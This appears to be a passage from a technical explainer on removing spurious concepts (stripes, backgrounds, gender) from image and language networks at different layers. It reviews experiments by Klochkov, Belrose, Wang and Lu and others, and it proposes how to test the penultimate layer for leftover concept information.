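For M7, penalising the penultimate layer alone was not enough. Klochkov and colleagues noticed that M7 narrows much more sharply than the others before its output layer. Its last convolutional layer reduces about 14,000 activations to 3,000, compared with a less than twofold reduction in M3 and M5. They suggest that this narrowing entangles the concept with other features, so that removing the concept afterwards also removes useful information. Penalising M7's second layer, its widest, along with the last one gave the most stable training and high accuracy.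 Penalising only the third layer could also work well, with little decline over time.

From these results they derived the rule of penalising most of the layers that precede a contraction, meaning those whose output is much larger than the next layer's. The penultimate layer is one of these, because the output layer reduces its output to ten scores. However, M3, M5 and M7 also differ in depth and filter size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the contraction. Widening only M7's last layer would be a more direct test.

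### Fifteen choices of layers in a residual network

To test the rule, Klochkov and colleagues trained a 14-layer residual network, similar to ResNet-50 but smaller, with the penalty applied at many sets of layers. Six of the network's layers precede a contraction: 4, 7, 8, 10, 11 and the penultimate layer, 13. The table lists results for the fifteen sets they published, each averaged over three runs of 100 passes through the data.

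| Penalised layers | Number that precede a contraction | Accuracy on plain digits | Accuracy on striped training digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 7, 8, 11, 13 | 4 | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| 4, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13 | 6 | 93.5% | 90.9% |
| 4, 7, 10, 13 | 4 | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| 4, 7, 8, 10, 13 | 5 | 89.4% | 93.2% |
| 4, 7, 10, 11, 13 | 5 | 86.1% | 90.5% |
| 2, 8, 10, 11 | 3 | 79.8% | 98.9% |
| 5, 6, 7, 13 | 2 | 74.5% | 97.4% |
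| 5, 7, 8, 9, 11 | 3 | 57.7% | 100.0% |
| 5, 7, 10 | 2 | 50.9% | 100.0% |
| 3, 7, 8 | 2 | 49.8% | 100.0% |
| 1, 2, 9, 12 | 0 | 47.0% | 100.0% |
| 5, 6, 9, 12 | 0 | 35.5% | 100.0% |
| 1, 6, 11 | 1 | 34.8% | 100.0% |
| 2, 4, 12 | 1 | 32.6% | 100.0% |
| 3, 5, 9 | 0 | 19.7% | 100.0% |

The published table has the headings of the last two columns the other way round, apparently by mistake, with the numbers for plain digits under "train" and those for striped digits under "test". As printed, the last row would describe a network that gets only 19.7% of its training digits right but every unfamiliar plain digit right. The published table also groups its rows from high to low by the "train" column, which makes sense only if that column measures success on plain digits.

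With the columns exchanged, the rule fits well. Every set with at least four layers from the list exceeds 86% on plain digits, and every set with at most one stays below 50%. The number of penalised layers can't explain this, since layers 5, 6, 9 and 12 together give only 35.5%. (The appendix leaves layer 11 off the list. On that shorter list the best set contains only three of the layers, so the threshold of four would fail.)

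But the table can't show whether penalizing the penultimate layer alone would have been enough, because it has no row for layer 13 by itself. All five of the best sets include layer 13, and only one of the other ten does. Every set with four or more listed layers also includes it. The gains could therefore come largely from layer 13, from the earlier layers, or from the combination. The row for layers 5, 6, 7 and 13 shows that penalizing the penultimate layer doesn't guarantee success, even when three earlier layers are penalized too.

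### Why did M7 fail?

The output layer receives only the penultimate activations, so whatever reduced M7's accuracy to 84% must have been present in those activations or missing from them. Any stripe information left in earlier layers wouldn't be enough to explain the drop, and a penalty on those layers can help only by changing the penultimate activations. Nonlinear remnants of the stripes, damaged task features and poor optimisation could each explain the failure.

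Nonlinear remnants are easy to construct for this dataset. The penalty targets whether an image has stripes, but the shortcut is their tilt. Plain parallel stripes have only five distinguishable tilts. Suppose two penultimate activations place these tilts at the corners of a regular pentagon centred on the origin, and place every unstriped digit at the origin. If the tilts are equally common, striped and unstriped images have the same mean, and the penalty is zero. Yet a linear output layer can identify the tilt perfectly by pointing one weight vector at each corner, which narrows the answer to two digits. On an unstriped digit, these activations give every class the same score, so a network that relies on them loses most of its evidence.

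The reconstruction loss may even encourage this, because the decoder is nonlinear and benefits from information about the stripes that a linear probe can't detect. But the decoder also needs information about the pen strokes, so the penalty is less likely to have removed them.

Klochkov and colleagues prefer the explanation that task features were damaged, which resembles the failure that Kumar and colleagues proved possible for linear probes. However, that proof assumes that task features help separate the concept's values. When a concept dataset contains the same digits in striped and plain versions, the pen strokes do little to help a probe tell the versions apart. M7's early accuracy of 96% also shows that its narrow last layer could support a good solution, although later training could still have destroyed that solution.

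Optimisation could have gone wrong because the penalty depends on an approximate probe. If the encoder changes faster than the probe, the gradient is computed from an outdated vector. Klochkov and colleagues report that small batches made training unstable, which they attribute to a poor approximation of the matrix in the gradient formula. A penalty closer to the input might give the encoder a more direct signal. It may also leave less room to encode the concept nonlinearly, since equal means at a wide layer constrain many more activations. Neither effect follows from the theory, because equal means at one layer don't imply equal means after the next nonlinear step.

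A few measurements on the trained network would separate the explanations. The table shows what each would predict if it were the only cause:

| Measurement on the frozen M7 | Nonlinear remnants | Damaged task features | Poor optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on striped training digits | high | low | high |
| New linear probe for stripes, fully trained | chance | chance | above chance |
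| New nonlinear probe for stripes | above chance | chance | above chance |
| Accuracy on plain digits after refitting the output layer on plain digits | high | low | high |

Giving the probe more updates per training step, with the penalty still only at the last layer, would also help if poor optimisation is the cause. Klochkov and colleagues don't report these tests for M7. The closest evidence comes from the residual network with penalties at layers 5, 6, 7 and 13, which had an accuracy of 97.4% on striped digits but 74.5% on plain ones. That it still did much better with the stripes suggests remnants or poor optimisation more than damaged pen strokes, although damage could have contributed.

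### Faces, birds and colours

Klochkov and colleagues also tried the deep penalty on four benchmarks with a spurious correlation:

- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognise blond hair and the concept is gender. The concept dataset included only people with brown hair, so that gender didn't coincide with hair colour.
- Waterbirds is the set of composite photographs from the first section, with the background as the concept.
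- In coloured MNIST, the task is to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are wrong, and colour matches the label 90% of the time, which makes it a better predictor than shape.
- The striped digits are the second version from the first section, which includes some plain images.

They compared the penalty with ordinary training and two other methods. Just Train Twice gives more weight to examples that a first network got wrong. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group directly, for which it needs to know every training example's group. The figures are worst-group accuracies:

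| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | Coloured MNIST | Striped digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 0.2% | 93.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1% | 86.0% | 71.5% | 91.1% |
| Deep concept penalty | 83.9% | 68.2% | 57.4% | 96.5% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 72.7% | 96.0% |

The penalty did well on CelebA and the striped digits. On coloured MNIST it helped a great deal on average, but the standard deviation over five runs was 16.8 points. On Waterbirds it was 17 points worse than ordinary training. Klochkov and colleagues suggest that low-level features such as backgrounds and colours are deeply ingrained and hard to remove. That would explain why the penalty didn't help on Waterbirds, but not why it did so much harm. Damage to the bird features or unstable training would explain the drop better. The comparison with other methods is also uneven. Klochkov and colleagues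 took the other methods' figures on CelebA and Waterbirds from earlier papers, and they always evaluated their own networks after the last pass through the data, while most competing methods select the best checkpoint from training.

A variation on the CelebA experiment left all blond men out of the training set. The penalty raised accuracy on blond men from 73.3% to 81.1% for ResNet-18 and from 76.8% to 80.3% for ResNet-50. For ResNet-50, though, accuracy on the worst of the remaining groups fell from 80.8% to 77.9%. The paper attributes the smaller network's better results to its having fewer contracting layers, but accuracy on blond men varied by 4 to 8.5 points between runs.

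These experiments can't show whether penalising the penultimate layer alone is enough. On ResNet-50, for example, the penalty always covered three convolutional layers, the 22nd, 40th and 49th. No runs penalised only the 49th, so it's unclear whether penalising the two earlier layers helped on CelebA or caused the damage on Waterbirds.

The same is true of the experiment on professors and primary school teachers, in which Klochkov and colleagues examined the network's internals instead of its accuracy. They collected photographs of 1,255 professors and 1,357 teachers in Britain and trained ResNet-18 to tell them apart. According to an automatic classifier, which they warn is biased towards men, about 16% of the professors and 67% of the teachers were women. They penalised gender at three layers, using concept examples from CelebA.

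After ordinary training, a linear probe could predict gender accurately, and the outputs were more sensitive to gender than to youth or glasses. With the penalty, the probe's accuracy at the last layer fell to chance for gender and dropped only slightly for youth and glasses. The outputs became less sensitive to all three concepts, and were now least sensitive to gender. This is encouraging, but the sensitivity score measures how the outputs respond along the probe's own direction. If the probe does no better than chance, that direction may no longer have much to do with gender. A low score is also little evidence against nonlinear traces of gender.

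### Concept examples from elsewhere or from the population

The concept dataset affects how much the penalty has to achieve. In one experiment, Klochkov and colleagues penalised layers 2 and 4 and replaced the digits in M7's concept dataset with the handwritten letters from the first section, so the network never saw a plain digit during training. Its accuracy on plain digits was only about 3% lower than with the original concept dataset. Removal learned on letters therefore carried over to digits, at least with two penalised layers.

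They reached a different conclusion about depth when the concept examples came from the same population as the training data. The aim was then a fair representation, from which anyone could train linear classifiers with similar output rates for men and women. For this they considered a penalty at the penultimate layer sufficient. They trained an encoder on CelebA without task labels, applied the penalty with gender as the concept, and then fitted logistic regressions for three attributes:

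| Attribute | Accuracy | Gap in output rates between genders | Largest gap within a task label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Attractive" | 70.9% | 14.5 points | 7.3 points |
| Bags under eyes | 80.4% | 3.2 points | 5.0 points |
| Big nose | 80.0% | 9.7 points | 7.6 points |

A rival method from 2022 had a gap of 14.8 points within task labels for "attractive", with an accuracy of 74.6%. For "big nose", that method did better on both measures. "Sufficient" here means competitive with another method, because a gap of 14.5 points is far from equal output rates. By Zhao and Gordon's inequality, the activation distributions for men and women must still have been at least 0.145 apart on the test data.

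Depth should matter less here because equal means in the population give every linear classifier the same average score for men and women in that population, which is close to what the experiment requires. The striped-digit networks faced a harder test because they learned the task only from striped digits and then had to classify plain ones, whereas this experiment involves no unfamiliar kind of image. Still, Klochkov and colleagues don't report results for a deeper penalty on the population data, so the claim that it would add nothing remains untested.

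### Corrections at other depths

Later work gives some support for acting before the last layer, though mostly with methods other than a concept-erasing penalty. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) comes closest to a controlled comparison of depth. It trains a teacher network on a small set of medical images without the shortcut, then trains a student network on a large set with the shortcut. Small linear classifiers attached to the student's layers are trained to match the teacher's predictions. Matching the teacher at intermediate layers reduced reliance on the shortcut significantly more than matching it only at the final layer. Unlike a concept penalty, this method also guides the student toward particular task features, so the benefit may come from better guidance rather than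 more thorough removal of the shortcut.

Removing the concept at the input goes further still. Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, worked with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches. They delete the patches that contain a shortcut, such as a coloured bandage next to a skin lesion, before the transformer processes the image. They compared this with Deep Feature Reweighting, which leaves the encoder alone and refits the last layer on data with equal numbers from every group. The worst-group accuracies are averages over three runs:

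| Dataset and shortcut | No correction | Last layer refitted on balanced groups | Patches deleted | Patches deleted and last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, bandages | 51.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% | 74.7% |
| Knee X-rays, hospital tags | 37.3% | 41.7% | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| Cartons, watermarks | 69.0% | 80.3% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Deleting patches worked far better than refitting the last layer for the X-rays, about equally well for the skin lesions and worse for the cartons, where refitting made a large difference. The two methods differ in the type of correction as well as in depth, since refitting doesn't erase anything from the activations. Deletion also requires a concept that occupies particular patches. When Kuhn and colleagues tried the method on CelebA, it picked out clothing, jewellery and neckties instead of gender. Their transformer had a worst-group accuracy above 90%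 on Waterbirds without any correction, so results from older convolutional networks on that benchmark may not carry over to newer architectures.

Another line of work leaves the concept in the activations and trains the later layers to ignore it. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, freeze the network up to a chosen layer, find a concept direction $v$ there, and penalise

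$$\left(\nabla_h s(h)^\top v\right)^2,$$

where $s(h)$ is a class score computed from that layer's activations. The penalty is small when a slight movement along $v$ barely changes the score. At the penultimate layer, the gradient is just the class's weight vector $w$, so a penalty of zero means $w^\top v = 0$. The output layer then ignores one direction, exactly as if a linear eraser had deleted it, and it can still use nonlinear traces. At an earlier layer the gradient varies from input to input, so the penalty also restricts some nonlinear uses of the concept.

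Dreyer and colleagues applied the penalty at the last convolutional layer. In VGG-16, an image network with further hidden layers after that one, the penalty raised accuracy on artificially brightened hand X-rays from 49.8% to 77.7%, compared with 78.8% on normal ones. On skin images with a message hidden in the pixel values, accuracy rose from 34.9% to 57.0%, compared with 74.3% on clean images. So a correction at one late layer can be nearly enough for one concept and clearly not enough for another. They call the choice of the best layer an open question.

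They also found that the choice of direction matters. In tests on VGG-16, they added the artefact to images and measured how the activations moved. The difference between group means had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average movement, while directions from logistic regression and similar probes stayed below 0.6. This is less of a problem for Klochkov and colleagues' penalty, because whether the penalty is zero depends only on the means, and strong regularisation turns their vector towards the difference between the means.

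*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) tested the gradient penalty on more medical data. With ResNet-50, the penalty outperformed the other corrections on all the datasets tested, and accuracy on images with the artefact came close to accuracy on clean ones. On heart recordings, it reduced how much the artefact contributed to the predictions but hardly changed how often moving along the concept direction raised the output.

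Anyone applying such a correction can try several layers and keep the best, but this requires validation examples that don't follow the usual correlation between the concept and the task label. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five correction methods, including the gradient penalty, on image datasets where such examples were scarce. They found that this scarcity made model selection and the tuning of a method's settings unreliable, and the choice of layer is one of those settings.

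## Does the concept stay in earlier layers, and when does that matter?

The concept can stay in earlier layers, and a penalty at the penultimate layer does little to discourage this. Its presence there does not affect a finished network's overall output rates if the penultimate activations are fully independent of the concept and the output layer receives no other input. It matters when someone builds on an earlier layer, trains the network further, or uses the network on data where the later layers no longer remove the concept.

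### How the last step can discard the concept

The data-processing inequality means that a later layer can't carry more information about the concept than the layer before it, but it allows the earlier layer to carry more. A post-hoc eraser placed after the penultimate layer leaves all earlier layers unchanged. A penalty during training can change them, but the network can also satisfy the penalty by changing only its last hidden layer.

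For example, suppose the layer before the penultimate one has two activations, $u_1 = t + g$ and $u_2 = g$, where $t$ is a task feature and $g$ is a concept feature. If the penultimate layer computes $u_1 - u_2$, it contains only $t$. The concept can still be read directly from $u_2$ one layer earlier, and the subtraction requires it there to cancel the $g$ in $u_1$.

Once the last step does this, the penalty stops pushing the concept out of the earlier layer. Write the last step as $h = Au$, ignoring any nonlinearity, and let $v$ be the direction in which the concept moves $u$, which is $(1,1)$ here. The gradient of the penalty $R$ along $v$ is

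$$v^\top \nabla_u R = v^\top A^\top \nabla_h R = (Av)^\top \nabla_h R = 0,$$

because $Av = 0$. The task loss has no gradient along $v$ either, for the same reason. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training, may gradually weaken features that the network doesn't need, but it won't weaken this one reliably, since the subtraction depends on it.

Removing only part of the concept from an earlier layer can even make things worse. Setting $u_2$ to zero removes the most obvious copy of the concept, but the penultimate activation then becomes $t + g$. LEACE would avoid this if $t$ and $g$ are uncorrelated, because it would remove $g$ from both activations.

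### Which layers pick up a shortcut?

Most layer-by-layer measurements come from networks trained without a concept-erasing penalty. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much each part of an image classifier contributes to the accuracy lost when the classifier learns a shortcut, a rule based on a spurious correlation. They divided each network into six blocks, the last being the output layer. They then trained some blocks on clean data, in which the concept did not predict the label, and the others on skewed data, in which it almost always did.

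Let $e_{ab}$ be the error on clean test images when the first few blocks learned from data of type $a$ and the remaining blocks from type $b$, where $c$ stands for clean and $s$ for skewed. They define two quantities for the first few blocks:

$$\text{encoding} = e_{ss} - e_{cs}, \qquad \text{forgetting} = e_{sc} - e_{cc}.$$

Encoding is the error that disappears when the first blocks learn from clean data and everything after them still learns from skewed data. Forgetting is the error that remains when the first blocks learn from skewed data and everything after them learns from clean data. Dividing both by the total loss, $e_{ss} - e_{cc}$, and adding one block at a time gives each block's share. All the blocks trained at the same time, so each could adapt to its neighbours throughout training.

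The table gives the shares for ResNet-18. The watermark is a handwritten digit in the corner of a photograph, and the digit matches the photograph's class. For CelebA, the concept is again gender.

| Measure and shortcut | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, watermark | 2.4% | 10.5% | 26.1% | 45.6% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| Encoding, Waterbirds | 6.7% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 27.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
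| Encoding, CelebA | 0.7% | −3.2% | 9.2% | 23.0% | 64.5% | 6.2% |
| Forgetting, watermark | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 19.3% | 76.1% |
| Forgetting, Waterbirds | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 28.6% | 67.0% |
| Forgetting, CelebA | −0.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 80.2% |

The network encodes the watermark mostly in its middle blocks and gender mostly in the block before the output layer. Where encoding happens also depends on the architecture. DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, did about 80% of its watermark encoding in the second and third blocks. In all four architectures tested, the output layer did little of the encoding (at most 17.5%, in one network on CelebA) but 67% to 88% of the forgetting.

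On Waterbirds, skewed training raised ResNet-18's error from 2.1% to 18.2%. The shares imply that putting a clean output layer on the skewed encoder would lower the error to about 7%. The skewed encoder must therefore still represent the birds fairly well, even though its original output layer relied on the background.

These figures don't show whether a probe could find the background in a given block. An encoder trained on clean data may also represent backgrounds, but they count towards encoding only if they cause errors in later layers. Each block's share also depends on the other blocks. When Tsoy and Konstantinov trained only the fifth block of ResNet-18 on clean data and the rest on watermarked data, that block prevented 66% of the accuracy loss. A single late block can thus prevent much of a shortcut's effect, but the most effective block varies with the dataset and architecture.

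Other studies link depth to the kind of shortcut. In *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features* (2025), Tsoy and Konstantinov found that adding a patch to every image of a class affected deeper layers more than adding it to only some of them. In *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (2024), Boland and colleagues report that in medical images, the visual complexity of a shortcut correlates with the depth at which its features appear and with how much the network relies on it. They attached classifiers to the intermediate layers of ResNet-18 and found that shortcuts made the network overconfident. They suggest that a shortcut spread over the whole image takes less processing to detect than one confined to a small area.

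### What probes miss in earlier layers

A linear probe may fail to find a concept in an early layer even though later layers can use it. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) demonstrated this in *Cause and Effect* with AlexNet, a 2012 image network. They trained it to tell cats from dogs on photographs that always had the correct word, "cat" or "dog", written across them. They then trained a linear probe and a second probe to detect the "cat" caption from the third layer's activations. The second probe had the same structure as the rest of the network and started from its weights.

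They compared each probe's output with the network's "dog" score, on a scale where 0.5 means no measurable relationship. Since no dog in the training data had a "cat" caption, the caption should lower the "dog" score and its absence should raise it. With the nonlinear probe, these two relationships measured 0.78 and 0.89. With the linear probe, all the relationships they tested had similar values, so they couldn't tell from it how the network used the caption.

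A concept can affect the output even when a probe with the structure of the remaining layers can't detect it, contrary to what Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili argue. In the XOR example from the second section, no probe can detect the concept, but flipping it flips the output. A trained probe can also fail to detect a concept because of poor optimisation or too few examples.

Concepts may also merge as they pass through the network. In a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, concept classifiers for sheep, cows and elephants at the last hidden layer all responded most strongly to scenes with dirt fields, such as racetracks. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili infer that the network had merged the animals into one broader concept because the differences between species didn't matter for recognising places. However, they used an earlier linear method for these classifiers, which may have missed distinctions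 that were still there.

The layer where a probe reads a concept most easily may not be the layer where the concept matters most to the output. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from one layer of BERT at a time, and measured how well the model could still fill in missing words. Erasure had a mild effect before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11 of 12, although earlier research had found that linear probes read parts of speech best from earlier layers. When they repeated the experiment with INLP, the largest effect was at layer 6. INLP deletes many more dimensions than LEACE, so its result may reflect damage to other information.

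### Changing only the end of a network

Last-layer retraining intentionally leaves the concept in the hidden activations. The best-known version is Deep Feature Reweighting, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). It refits only the output layer, on data with balanced groups, so any probe could recover the concept from the hidden activations exactly as well as before.

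The method can only reduce how much the output layer uses the concept. For a counterfactual pair $x$ and $x'$, let $d = h(x) - h(x')$ be the difference between their penultimate activations. From $x'$ to $x$, the gap between the scores of classes $j$ and $k$ changes by $(w_j - w_k)^\top d$, so it stays the same only if $w_j - w_k$ is orthogonal to $d$. Balancing the groups makes the background useless as a predictor on its own, but it doesn't ensure that $w_j - w_k$ is orthogonal to every such $d$.

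Wang and Lu measured what remains. Let $p$ be the original network's class probabilities for an image, $p'$ its probabilities for the same image without the cue (their word for a visual concept such as the background), and $\tilde p$ the probabilities after a correction. Their *cue residual* is

$$\frac{D(\tilde p,\, p')}{D(p,\, p')},$$

where $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A residual of 0 means that the correction fully reproduces the cue-free prediction. The table gives averages for ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. UrbanCars contains composite images in which both the background and a second object usually match the type of car.

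| Method | Weights trained to correct the shortcut | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, residual | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 75.8% | 0.89 | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| Last-layer retraining | output layer | 89.8% | 0.61 | 66.2% | 0.68 |
| Just Train Twice | whole network | 88.2% | 0.68 | 65.0% | 0.74 |
| Group DRO | whole network | 91.0% | 0.64 | 68.9% | 0.70 |

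Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 14 points but left a residual of 0.61, so much of the background's influence remained despite the gain in accuracy. The frozen encoder can't be the only cause, because the two methods that retrained the whole network left slightly larger residuals.

The absolute values need some caution, and comparing methods is more informative than any single figure. By the stated definition, a network with no correction should have a residual of exactly 1, because $\tilde p$ and $p$ are then the same. The reported values for ordinary training are 0.89 and 0.92, so the calculation must have differed from the definition in some way.

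A more extreme case comes from *machine unlearning*, which aims to remove the influence of particular training examples, ideally leaving a network indistinguishable from one that never learned from them. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) deliberately built a method that couldn't achieve this. They took a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes of small photographs, chose one class to forget, and froze the encoder. They then trained the output layer to copy the original network's outputs with the forgotten class's score set to minus infinity.

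The network passed the usual tests of its outputs, even though every hidden activation was the same as before. It no longer recognised any images of the forgotten class. Among six methods, the procedure ranked first on an attack meant to detect whether an image was in the training data, and second on similarity to the outputs of a network retrained without the class. It took 6.2 seconds, while the other methods took about 30 to 60 times as long.

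Some serious unlearning methods had a similar problem. Jeon and colleagues plotted the encoders' activations in two dimensions. For two of the three established methods shown, the forgotten class's images were still grouped much as they were in the original network. In the network retrained without that class, they were scattered across several clusters. Jeon and colleagues also froze each encoder, attached a new, randomly initialized output layer, and trained that layer on 2% of the data. They conclude that many recent methods leave enough information in the intermediate layers to recover the forgotten class with little effort.

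The parallel with concept removal is imperfect because the forgotten class is one of the task's own labels. A network never trained on pictures of cats may also separate them from dogs to some extent, using features it learned for other animals, so information about the class in a hidden layer isn't necessarily left over from the deleted examples. The retrained network is therefore a better standard of comparison than zero information. But the experiment shows that the outputs alone aren't enough to determine whether an encoder has changed.

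### Replacing a cue's activations layer by layer

In the same paper, *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu examine how a cue's influence spreads through a network. For each image $x$ they construct a copy $x'$ without the original cue. In Waterbirds, for example, a bird on water moves to land. They use only pairs in which this lowers the score of the originally predicted class by at least 0.5. Each pair then goes through the following procedure:

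1. Run the network on both images and store the activations at every tested layer.
2. At one layer, take the activations for $x$ and replace those at the cue's location with the ones for $x'$.
3. Run the rest of the network on this mixture and record the class score.
4. Start again from the stored activations and repeat this for each of the other layers.

They compute two scores per layer. *Locality* is the share of the difference between the two sets of activations that lies at the cue's own location. If $\delta_l(u)$ is the difference at position $u$ of layer $l$ and $M_l$ is the set of positions the cue covers, locality is

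$$\frac{\sum_{u \in M_l} \lVert \delta_l(u) \rVert}{\sum_{u} \lVert \delta_l(u) \rVert}.$$

*Withdrawability* is the share of the cue's effect on the output that the replacement undoes. With $k$ as the originally predicted class and $\tilde s_l$ as its score after the replacement at layer $l$, it is

$$\frac{s_k(x) - \tilde s_l}{s_k(x) - s_k(x')}.$$

Suppose the "waterbird" score is 8 with a water background and 5 with a land background. If replacing the background's activations at an early layer lowers the score from 8 to 5.3, withdrawability is 0.9. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 7.7, withdrawability is 0.1.

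In 80% to 89% of pairs, locality fell before withdrawability. At that point, the cue's effect had begun to spread to other positions, but replacing the activations at the cue's original location could still undo most of the effect. Wang and Lu say that *lock-in* begins when withdrawability is at most 0.2 for three tested layers in a row. Lock-in occurred in 86% to 93% of pairs. Its median starting point ranged from 0.57 of the network's depth, for ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds, to 0.66, for ResNet-50 on UrbanCars.

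The procedure replaces only the activations at the cue's own location, so lock-in doesn't mean that the cue has become impossible to remove. At any layer, including the penultimate one, replacing all the activations with those from $x'$ would restore the cue-free output exactly, because the rest of the network would then compute the same thing as it does for $x'$. Wang and Lu acknowledge that other interventions could still work after lock-in. A concept-erasing penalty at the penultimate layer acts on the whole activation vector, so their result doesn't show that such a penalty comes too late.

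The architecture makes some lock-in inevitable. A vision transformer has one activation vector for each image patch, plus a class token that gathers information from all the patches. In the standard design, the output layer receives only the class token. The procedure never replaces that token, so applying it after the last block can't change the output, wherever the cue's information is.

ResNet-50's output layer receives the average of a 7-by-7 grid of activations rather than a class token. The procedure replaces every cell that is at least a quarter background. If withdrawability is still 0.2 or less after the last block, at least 80% of the background's effect on the score must come from cells that are more than three-quarters bird. This is possible because each cell depends on a wide area of the image, but it would be surprising when the bird is small.

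The layer at which a local correction is applied still seems to matter. Wang and Lu trained a module to reconstruct what the activations at the cue's location would be without the cue, and a second network to choose the layer for each image. On Waterbirds, this gave a cue residual of 0.14 and a worst-group accuracy of 93.8%, compared with 0.27 and 91.4% when the module always acted at the best single layer. The method needs a mask showing where the cue is, so it suits backgrounds and objects better than concepts such as gender.

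### Erasing a concept at every layer

*LEACE* introduces *concept scrubbing*, which applies the linear eraser at every layer of a network. Erasing once is often not enough, because the next layer can turn nonlinear traces of the concept into linear ones, as squaring the activation does in the second section's example. Erasing after each layer removes the new linear traces as they appear.

The erasers have to be fitted in order, because removing the concept from the first layer changes the activations in the second. An eraser fitted to the second layer of the original network might miss part of the concept in the changed activations. Concept scrubbing therefore fits an eraser to the first layer's activations, applies it, passes the result to the next layer, and repeats this for each remaining layer. According to Belrose and colleagues, INLP is unsuitable for this because it damages so much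 other information that a language model's output becomes gibberish.

In 2023, they tested scrubbing on language models from Meta's LLaMA family and EleutherAI's Pythia family, again removing part-of-speech information. The table gives the models' average loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The random control deletes the same number of dimensions in random directions, and the last column gives the loss from predicting words by their frequency alone.

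| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random deletion had almost no effect on the larger models, but scrubbing more than doubled the loss of every model. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. They attribute SAL's larger effect to collateral damage and note that with SAL alone, they would have overestimated this reliance.

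LEACE probably also overestimates how much a model relies on the concept. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than a predictor that ignores context. Lost information alone wouldn't explain this, because a model could still predict from word frequencies. The later layers, whose weights stayed frozen, must have processed the edited activations badly.

The experiment also does not show whether scrubbing would make a classifier ignore a narrower concept, such as gender, while keeping its accuracy. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on narrower concepts and suggest applying the erasers during training. They warn that the network might then learn to encode the concept nonlinearly, as can happen with a linear penalty.

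### When retained information matters

Information in earlier layers becomes available again if someone attaches a new output layer to one of them. In the subtraction example, a classifier that receives $u_1$ and $u_2$ can read the concept directly from $u_2$, even though the original output layer receives only $t$. Developers who reuse a network for a second task may attach the new output layer to an earlier layer because earlier layers often contain details that are missing from the penultimate layer.

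Fine-tuning (continuing to train a network on new data) can bring the concept back without any change to the architecture. In the example, the penultimate layer computes $u_1 - u_2$. If the concept helps to predict the new task label, training may slightly change one weight so that the layer computes $u_1 - 0.9u_2$, which equals $t + 0.1g$ and so contains the concept again. Fine-tuning could not recover the concept this way if the network had lost it at the input.

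A change in the data can have the same effect even if the weights stay fixed. Suppose the new images come from a different camera, and $u_2$ responds to the concept half as strongly as before while $u_1$ responds as it did. The subtraction then leaves $t + 0.5g$. If an earlier layer had removed the concept from both activations, the subtraction would not need to cancel it.

The privacy risk of sharing activations depends on which layer they come from. A company might share embeddings, which are activations that other people use as input for search or classification. Embeddings from a penultimate layer that is fully independent of the concept reveal nothing about it on their own, but those from an earlier layer may reveal it. Publishing the whole network carries the same risk as sharing earlier layers, because anyone with the weights and an input can compute every layer's activations.

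Bypass connections carry the concept around the point of removal. The simplest is a direct link from an early layer to the output layer, but the language models in the scrubbing experiment have a less obvious one. Each block adds its result to a main stream of activations that runs through the whole network. Belrose and colleagues placed their erasers after the normalisation step at each block's input, which in this design lies on a branch off the main stream. The erasers therefore changed what the blocks received but not what was already in the stream, so the concept could still reach the output layer unless another eraser was placed just before that layer.

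None of these routes exists if the network is frozen and strictly sequential, and its penultimate activations are fully independent of the concept on the data in use. This is true even if the background of every photograph could be identified from the earlier layers.

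## How can one test whether the penultimate layer still carries the concept?

A test can show that the penultimate layer still carries the concept, but no finite test can prove that the concept is gone. If a new probe beats chance on examples not used to fit the probe or the eraser, the activations contain information about the concept. If the probe does no better than chance, the concept may be absent, or the probe may be too simple, badly trained or short of data. A thorough test therefore uses several kinds of probe. It also includes probing among examples with the same task label, because the concept can remain detectable there even when probes on the full dataset do no better than chance.

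### Setting up the test

A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the network and the eraser, so that the activations stay the same while a probe trains.
2. Compute the penultimate activations of new examples with known concept values. Use some of them to train probes, some to choose the best probe, and the rest to score it.
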